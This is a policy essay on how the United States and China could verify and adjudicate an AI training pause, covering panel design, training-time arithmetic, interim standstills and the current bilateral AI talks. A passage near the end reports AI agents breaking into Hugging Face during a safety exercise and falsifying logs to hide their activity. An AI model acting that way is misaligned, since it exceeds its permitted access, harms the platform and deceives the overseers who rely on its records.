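The United States and China have both rejected international rulings against them. The United States refused to accept the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment that it had acted unlawfully against Nicaragua. China took no part in the case that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea and dismissed the tribunal's award in 2016. Both governments are more likely to accept a panel that can only establish facts and apply an agreed limit than one that can give them orders.

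A third government would be a poor choice for the neutral seat. Both sides could put pressure on it over trade, chips or military protection, and its vote would look like a choice between allies. An individual serving in a personal capacity would be easier to defend as neutral. The WTO forbids governments to instruct its panellists, and members of its Appellate Body could not be affiliated with any government.

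Nationality would still matter. The court in the Indus case has an American chairman and a second American member, alongside members from Belgium, Jordan and Australia. In a dispute between the United States and China, nobody from either country could fill a neutral seat, and China might object to citizens of close American allies. Both governments might consider people from Singapore or Switzerland, but experience with the largest training runs is concentrated in the United States and China, and many people from other countries who have that experience have worked for an American or Chinese company.

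One neutral person would also need an unusual range of skills. It takes an engineer to judge whether a run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, but it may take a lawyer to judge whether a particular adjustment counts as training. India and Pakistan spent years arguing over which kind of specialist should hear their case. A panel of three with at least one engineer and one lawyer could hear both kinds of question, which would avoid that argument.

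It is safest to choose these people before anyone has made an accusation. The two governments could approve a list of perhaps 20 names when they sign the agreement, and each could strike out anyone it distrusts. For each complaint, an outside official would draw three names from the list by lot within a day or two. The World Bank's six-year pause suggests that this official should have a deadline and no discretion to wait. People whose terms had ended should stay on the list until their successors arrived, so that neither government could shut down the panel by refusing to approve replacements.

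## Could a ruling come before the other side resumes training?

A correct ruling cannot save the pause if State A has already resumed training. How long A can safely wait depends partly on how quickly State B could finish a forbidden run.

### How fast a forbidden run could finish

The training times below are simple arithmetic, not published estimates. Suppose B has 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of just under 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a training run using all of them would pass a limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

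A run large enough to put B ahead would take much longer. The largest training run publicly known in mid-2026 was for xAI's model Grok 4. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. B would need about 146 days to match that with its 100,000 chips, or about 29 days with 500,000.

Some real sites are even larger. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Prometheus data centre had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100 chips in May 2026, and Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in China, had the equivalent of about 130,000 in January.

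| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 146 days |
| 130,000 (Zhangbei, January 2026) | 5 hours | 113 days |
| 500,000 | 84 minutes | 29 days |
| 760,000 (Prometheus, May 2026) | 55 minutes | 19 days |
| 1.1 million (Colossus 2, as projected for July 2026) | 38 minutes | 13 days |

No commission could rule before B passed the limit, but a late ruling might still be useful because A mainly worries that B will build something better than either side had when the pause began. A run of 10^24 FLOP is one five-hundredth the size of Grok 4's training run. The next table shows how much of a Grok 4-sized run B could complete within the time limits of older procedures and one draft.

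| Time limit | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 760,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days, for an explanation under the draft by Scher and colleagues | 3% | 17% | 26% |
| 35 days, for the Iran deal's stages before the Security Council | 24% | Finished | Finished |
| 65 days, for the fastest return of UN sanctions on Iran | 44% | Finished | Finished |
| About six months, between regular US–Soviet sessions | Finished | Finished | Finished |

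B might be slower than this. If it had to keep serving users and could spare only a fifth of its 100,000 chips, the run would take two years. B would also need computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. But B could have finished its experiments before the pause and kept a run ready to start, and A could not know whether it had.

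The size of run that matters will also change. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take 760,000 chips about 96 days. If B has to match a run of that size, A has more time.

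Better methods, however, shorten the time that training takes. Estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the computing power needed for a given result falls each year to between a third and a tenth of what it was. After one more year of such progress, 500,000 chips could produce the equivalent of Grok 4 in three to ten days. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks that more efficient use of computing power accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. A limit set in FLOP would not account for such gains in efficiency.

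A fixed deadline would therefore become outdated as data centres grow. The size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and some versions of a pause would let both sides keep adding chips. Negotiators could instead set the deadline by the size of the suspected site. If they wanted a ruling before B could complete a quarter of a training run the size of Grok 4's, the commission would have about 37 days for a site with 100,000 chips and about 5 days for one with 760,000.

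### When should State A wait?

Let p be the probability A assigns to B cheating, and suppose a reliable ruling will arrive in t days. L(t) is what A loses by waiting that long if B is cheating, and C is what A loses by ending the pause if B is innocent.

If B is cheating, A will resume in either case, and waiting only makes it resume later. If B is innocent, waiting saves the pause. A should therefore wait if

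p·L(t) < (1 − p)·C,

or, in another form, if p is below C / (C + L(t)).

With Gan's illustrative payoffs, C is 1.5 and the most A can lose by waiting is 0.4. If no ruling ever comes, the threshold is 1.5 / 1.9, the same 79% as before.

Now suppose that B has 100,000 chips and that A's loss grows steadily from zero to 0.4 over the 146 days of B's run. After 35 days the loss is about 0.1. If A thinks there is an even chance that B is cheating, waiting adds an average loss of 0.05 and avoids one of 0.75. A should wait for the ruling unless it is already more than 94% sure that B is cheating.

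With 500,000 chips, B would finish on day 29, and A would have lost the full 0.4 before a ruling that took 35 days arrived. The threshold would fall back to 79%, the same as with no commission. A ruling within five days would raise it to about 96%.

Gan's payoffs may understate how much a government fears being left behind. If the loss from being left behind were ten times as large, A would wait 35 days for a ruling on the 100,000-chip site only if it was less than 61% sure that B was cheating. If no ruling were coming, A would resume training once it was 27% sure.

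Rulings can also be wrong. Let m be the probability that the commission misses a real breach, f the probability that it finds a breach where there was none, and D the full loss from falling behind. If A always follows the ruling, it should wait if

p·[(1 − m)·L(t) + m·D] < (1 − p)·(1 − f)·C.

The table shows how sure A would have to be before resuming at once made sense, for a site with 100,000 chips.

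| Ruling after 35 days | Gan's payoffs | Falling behind costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 61% |
| Misses 1 breach in 10, wrongly finds a breach in 1 innocent case in 20 | 92% | 53% |
| Misses half of all breaches, wrongly finds a breach in 3 innocent cases in 10 | 81% | 30% |
| No ruling at all | 79% | 27% |

A commission that made mistakes as often as in the third row would be hardly better than none, even if it ruled quickly. If A greatly feared falling behind, getting the same poor ruling after five days would raise its threshold only from 30% to 34%, while the more accurate ruling in the second row would give a threshold of 53% even after 35 days. At a site of this size, then, a more accurate ruling is worth waiting several weeks for.

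If B is guilty, an "unresolved" finding is similar to a missed breach. A has lost time waiting for the finding and knows little more than when it complained, but is still expected to keep the pause.

The formula helps show what A and B disagree about, although no government would settle the question with it and the two would disagree about p. Two officials who both think B is probably innocent may give opposite advice because one believes a month's delay would lose only a month and the other believes it could lose everything.

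### What a month of waiting costs

A state that kept its chips, researchers and pre-pause models could restart quickly. If A and B had equal computing power and B resumed training 35 days earlier, A would stay about 35 days behind. A could catch up if it had more chips. For example, a site the size of Prometheus could do 35 days of Zhangbei's work in about six days.

Developers can also reach older levels of ability again quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do 23 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The original run took 90 to 100 days.

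The state with fewer chips is in a worse position. Zhangbei would need about 205 days to do what Prometheus does in 35. These figures compare single sites rather than national totals, but they suggest that the state with fewer chips has more reason to resume early.

China probably also starts from behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the leading open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. A 35-day wait by the United States would use up about a fifth of a six-month lead, while the same wait by China would widen the gap.

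All of this assumes that a one-day head start doesn't grow. If B's new models speed up its research, its lead will grow even after A resumes. Evidence that AI is accelerating AI research became much stronger in 2026, though it is still hard to interpret.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text or code it has not seen before, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

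Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At the 2026 rate, B could achieve a drop of that size in about six months, or a fifth of it in 35 days. But equal drops in the score may not mean equal gains in ability, and the data come from one company's tests on its own code.

OpenAI attributes the faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, so the curve is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it appears. But Pachocki warned that an avalanche of fundamental advances in training could come "as soon as 2027", and OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

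Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to test whether such gains would sustain themselves. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if

e₁ + e₂·e₃ > 1.

Here e₁ is how strongly the discovery of better methods responds to existing methods, e₂ is how strongly it responds to more capable AI, and e₃ is how strongly AI capability responds to better methods. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless developers keep adding people or chips.

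The paper calculates from limited data that, for the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on a combined index of AI capability would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. It estimates that the actual increase since the launch of coding agents has been roughly 9% per point, and this figure appears to be rising. That suggests the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026. Two of its authors nevertheless said in METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

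Other signs are harder to convert into research speed. Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain is unclear. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month. Heavy use shows that researchers find the agents helpful, but not how much sooner they finish a better model.

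A secret project would also face bottlenecks. AI systems can suggest and write more experiments, but running them still requires chips, which B would be trying to hide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that gains compound from one development cycle to the next but can stop compounding as further progress becomes harder. If a cycle takes months, B would have little time to benefit from compounding during a 35-day inquiry.

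Suppose, for illustration, that B's speed of progress doubles every 90 days. Its lead, measured in days of progress at the original speed, would grow as follows.

| Length of wait | B's lead at a steady speed | B's lead if its speed doubles every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 35 days | 35 days | 40 days |
| 65 days | 65 days | 84 days |
| 183 days | 183 days | 402 days |

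Compounding makes little difference over five weeks but a great deal over six months, so it is a better argument for a short deadline than for resuming at once. On the evidence from 2026, A could reasonably assume that a few weeks' delay would set it back by little more than those weeks, but it could not assume the same about waiting for a half-yearly session.

That judgement may not last. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. They think AI systems could then produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years. If A's leaders believed B was close to that point, they might see even a three-week inquiry as too risky. Stopping the suspected work during the inquiry would help more than speeding up the procedure.

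### What an interim standstill would stop

An interim standstill makes waiting for a ruling less risky because B can't extend its lead at a site where the disputed work has stopped. Neither the Iran deal nor the draft by Scher and colleagues provides for an automatic standstill, so the design below is an inference, and no government has tried it on AI.

B's lightest duty would be to admit inspectors to the suspected site. They could count the chips, watch the power meters and stop anyone deleting logs. B could still continue a training run, but only while the inspectors watched. Because inspections would burden B little, any complaint that passed a basic check could trigger one automatically.

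A temporary shutdown would protect A better but cost much more. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips have a working life of four years, three idle weeks would waste about $45 million, and B's company may also lose customers. A fund that both governments paid into could compensate the company if the complaint proved unfounded, without penalising A for an honest mistake.

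B could avoid much of that cost by leaving the chips on and cutting the fast connections between groups of them. The chips could still answer users' questions if the model fitted within one group, but a group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 229 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such limits would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

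B might respond by moving the work. According to the same study, several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. The standstill should therefore also restrict traffic between B's other declared data centres.

A standstill at declared sites would not slow training at undeclared ones. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Many of these chips are probably scattered among ordinary businesses, but a secret project that had gathered a tenth of the median number could complete about 9% of a training run the size of Grok 4's in three weeks.

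In return, A would accept a ban on resuming its own training for the same period. Otherwise, B would be switching off equipment while its rival moved ahead. A would need to know exactly when the ban ended, or a temporary promise could become indefinite. A possible timetable follows.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A files its complaint, and its ban on resuming training begins |
| 1 | Inspectors reach B's site and secure the logs |
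| 3 | The panel decides whether the evidence justifies cutting connections or shutting down chips |
| 5 | B gives its explanation |
| 14 | Inspectors report the facts |
| 21 | The panel rules |
| 28 | The standstill expires automatically |

This timetable would work only if sensors and logs were in place before the complaint. Even then, B could still train before the panel's decision on day 3. With 100,000 chips, it could complete about 2% of a run the size of Grok 4's, and with 760,000, about 16%. For the largest sites, negotiators might prefer to cut the connections on day 1 and let the panel restore them later.

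A ruling would normally end the standstill before day 28. If the panel rejected the complaint, B would reconnect its chips. If it confirmed a breach, the agreement's penalties would apply instead. If it left the case unresolved, closer monitoring would replace the shutdown. If the panel failed to rule at all, the standstill would expire on day 28, and A would regain whatever right to respond it had before it complained.

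If B is guilty, it could try to stall until the standstill ends on that date, as Iran had reason to do before the snapback deadline in 2025.

### If B stalls

B could stall without refusing to cooperate. It might wait until the deadline to answer, question the inspectors' qualifications, ask for a new translation or say that a key engineer was on leave. Each of these could be reasonable, but together they could delay the ruling past day 28.

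Neither side should gain time from its own delay. If B held up the inspectors for ten days, A's ban would still end on day 28, but the restrictions on B's site would last until day 38. The panel could excuse a short delay for a genuine emergency, but it could not extend A's ban without A's consent.

The rule must also apply to A. Otherwise, a government that wanted to resume training could complain, withhold its evidence and wait for the ban to expire. Any days A wasted should lengthen its own ban.

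An innocent B would lose business each day it delayed, so it would have a good reason to answer quickly. The threat is weaker if B is training at a hidden site, because B may gladly leave a declared data centre idle to protect the hidden one.

### If A complains for advantage

A might file a complaint to interrupt a rival company's service, learn about the rival's data centre or prepare an excuse for leaving the pause. With standstills of up to 28 days, monthly complaints could keep B's site shut almost continuously.

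The panel's decision on day 3 would stop the weakest complaints before they caused a shutdown. The panel should also refuse a second shutdown of the same site on the same evidence. But a government with good satellites can usually find something odd at a large data centre, so A could keep filing complaints that were just plausible enough to pass.

A stronger safeguard would make a shutdown as burdensome for A as for B. If A asked B to switch off a site with 10% of B's declared computing power, A would have to switch off 10% of its own. Using percentages instead of numbers of chips would prevent a state with far more chips from shutting down its rival while giving up only a small share of its own computing power. A would gain little commercially from the shutdown, and inspectors could check its idle chips as they check B's.

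This safeguard could also discourage honest complaints, so it should apply only to shutdowns. A could still request inspectors or an explanation without switching off its own chips. If A did request a shutdown, it should be able to switch its chips back on as soon as the inspectors found solid evidence against B. If A was sincerely worried but unsure, it could begin with the inspectors and ask for a shutdown only if their first readings strengthened its suspicion.

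## Could the current US–China AI talks become such a commission?

Most proposals for an AI pause focus on the United States and China, and the two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026. They now have a dialogue on AI risks and have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to pause any training, so there is no breach to consider. But the Standing Consultative Commission also spent most of its time on routine business, and adapting a forum that already meets would be easier than creating one after an accusation.

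### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 put an official AI dialogue on the agenda. An AI governance centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Specialists in the DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published on a Stanford University website, were less certain what the new channels would achieve.

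The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks.

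Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and each government then published its own summary of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages on AI. They are nearly identical, and both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. China kept "AI", though its foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

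Neither passage contains a complaint procedure, a deadline for replies, a right to inspect or a limit on training. No other published text is known to add any of these. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel and what each side would tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command.

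Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the dialogue, the channel or a pause. The presidents also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole.

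The American account went further. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account doesn't mention that agreement either. The two governments have no joint text to consult if they later disagree about what they promised in Shenzhen.

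### An alert is different from a complaint

| Job of a commission | What the talks offer so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a complaint | A planned channel for alerts, and a dialogue in which either side could raise a concern | A duty to answer, with a deadline |
| Establishing facts | Planned exchanges about testing methods | Inspections, access to logs, agreed experts |
| Deciding whether there was a breach | Nothing | A limit to apply and someone to apply it |
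| Authorising or restraining a response | Nothing | A pause, with terms for resuming training |

The channel comes closest to doing the first job, but a government would use it to report an accident that began in its own country and might spread. A complaint would come from the other government, and the accused state would have a reason to deny it.

The evidence would be different too. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely subject for an alert is an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The victim of a break-in has its own records to compare with the other government's explanation. A secret training run has no foreign victim, so if State A used the channel to ask about State B's data centre, it would still have only its satellite images and intelligence to check the answer against.

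### Positions on slowing development

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he announced joint guardrails. These could be anything from shared safety tests to limits on training, so for now they are weak evidence that he would accept a pause.

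Xi speaks more readily about risk, but he has not publicly offered in these talks to slow AI development. Neither Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), which announced the September agreement, nor the official account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a slowdown. A foreign ministry spokesman also said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

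The United States is meanwhile trying to slow only China. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Four days later Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules. Beijing could therefore easily read an American proposal for a pause as another way to preserve the American lead.

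According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A pause would therefore require the United States to stop using its lead and China to stop closing the gap.

### How much machinery do the talks need?

McGuire thought the relationship might not allow much more than September's modest results. Two researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, also described a fairly narrow role for the channel. Kyle Chan expected it to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders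 quickly.

The case for starting small is that both countries benefit from containing accidents, whichever is ahead. They can exchange testing methods and warnings without opening a data centre to a rival or agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Their technical staff would also get to know each other before they had to discuss an accusation.

Some commentators in China want the talks to go further. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out an agenda for the November dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, based partly on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiating team. It wants the two governments to define major risks and serious loss of control, then agree which incidents they must report, how quickly, and with what information. It also asks what should happen if a government fails to report.

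That last question could lead to a complaint procedure. Suppose a Chinese hospital traced an attack to an American AI agent, and the US government had sent no alert. China would want to know whether the US had missed the incident or concealed it. To impose any consequence for the failure, the two governments would need a way to ask that question, examine the answer and decide whether the duty to report had applied, which would in effect be a small compliance procedure.

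A fuller version of the talks might resemble the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1988. Staff in each capital were on duty around the clock to exchange the notices that arms control agreements required, such as those for missile launches. The centres did not judge violations, but the notices gave each government something specific to check.

Other suggestions would widen the talks without making them better at handling complaints. In the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Common release standards might prevent accidents, but a state that secretly trained a model would not need to release it.

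The Chinese experts in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cared more about carrying out what the presidents had already agreed. Wu Xinbo, of Fudan University, wanted working teams on both sides to communicate more. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, wanted Washington to deal with the friction its chip rules had caused. His comments suggest that Beijing would expect any forum on AI restraint to discuss American export controls as well. Each side would probably bring its own grievance, as in the US–Soviet commission.

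### Governments need reports from their own companies

If a foreign government asked Washington about an attack by an AI agent, American officials would first have to ask the AI companies. Triolo told VOA that before the US and China can usefully agree on a threshold for notifying each other, both need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI says it did not learn until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If a foreign government had complained on 13 July under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the five-day deadline for an explanation would have passed before OpenAI knew this.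 The US government might have wrongly denied American involvement in good faith.

Yuyuan Tantian quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggests that California could try out cooperation while the federal government moves more slowly. The state has a starting point in a law it passed in 2025, which gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. But the reports go to a state office, and 15 days would be too long to meet most deadlines a commission might set.

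Under a pause, governments would need more than incident reports, because a forbidden training run that goes smoothly is not an incident. Companies would also have to declare their chips, report large runs before starting them and keep logs. Suppose a company in State B exceeded the limit without telling its government. When State A complained, B's officials would find nothing in their files and would probably deny the breach. If they discovered the run a month later, their correction would look like an admission that they had lied. Prompt reports from the company would let them correct the mistake before A treated it as a deliberate breach.

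### Would the talks survive a serious dispute?

The two governments have already let one AI dialogue lapse. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on official talks in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. No second round seems to have followed. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi announced their agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but there was no continuing forum to develop it. The officials who met in September 2026 started again under a different arrangement.

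Military talks have a longer record, and in some respects a worse one. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling talks between senior commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on two unrelated matters, climate change and drug smuggling. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The meetings on safety at sea resumed in April 2024, about 20 months after China cancelled them. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

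Those meetings were supposed to prevent dangerous misunderstandings, but they stopped when the danger was greater than usual. An AI commission would have to avoid a similar gap, because in 20 months a site with 100,000 H100 chips could complete about four training runs the size of Grok 4's.

Disputes have not always stopped such contacts. The same maritime forum held its annual meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, only days after the new chip restrictions, and agreed on an agenda for its 2027 working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). Similarly, when Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Stopping routine notices is a less effective protest than visibly cancelling a meeting of senior officials, and it may leave both sides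 more exposed to an accident.

Triolo thought the incident channel could also remain useful in tense periods, if the two sides could protect sensitive information. The dialogue looks more fragile because it is part of the trade talks. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue might stop because of tariffs. The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

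No earlier channel has had to handle the hardest case, a dispute about AI itself. If an accusation of secret training leaked, it would probably become a political crisis within hours, and the officials meant to examine it would be under pressure to walk out.

### The smallest steps towards a consultative body

The incident channel could become a consultative body even without inspectors, judges or a pause. The following changes are inferences from the older agreements, and neither government has proposed them.

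1. Either government may ask about the other's conduct, including "ambiguous" situations, and may do so without alleging a breach.
2. The other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within 10 days, explaining how its answer resolves the concern.
3. Each names a permanent representative with technical staff. They meet at least twice a year, and either can call an extra session within a week.
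4. The representatives keep an agreed, confidential record of every question, answer and common definition.
5. Each government requires its AI companies to report serious incidents and large training runs.

The second step would probably change the most. At present, a government could leave a worrying message unanswered. With a deadline, failing to reply would at least clearly break a promise.

The representatives should also keep meeting if the trade talks break down. That might mean moving the AI dialogue out of the trade mechanism. A purely technical forum would lack the seniority of He Lifeng and Bessent, but the representatives could still refer questions they can't settle to those two officials. Complaints under the 2020 trade agreement already go to more senior officials in this way, so the arrangement would be familiar to both governments.

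Before any pause, the body could take up smaller questions, such as why one side had failed to report an incident or what the promise about human control of military operations covers. A dispute over a late alert would be a fairly safe first test of whether the two governments answer each other's questions.

The two governments can build such institutions quickly when they want to. The Board of Trade, which followed the May summit, first met by video on 13 November, about six months later. The first four steps might take about as long, since they need only an exchange of letters and some staff. The reporting rules would probably take longer, because a national requirement in the United States would likely need an act of Congress.
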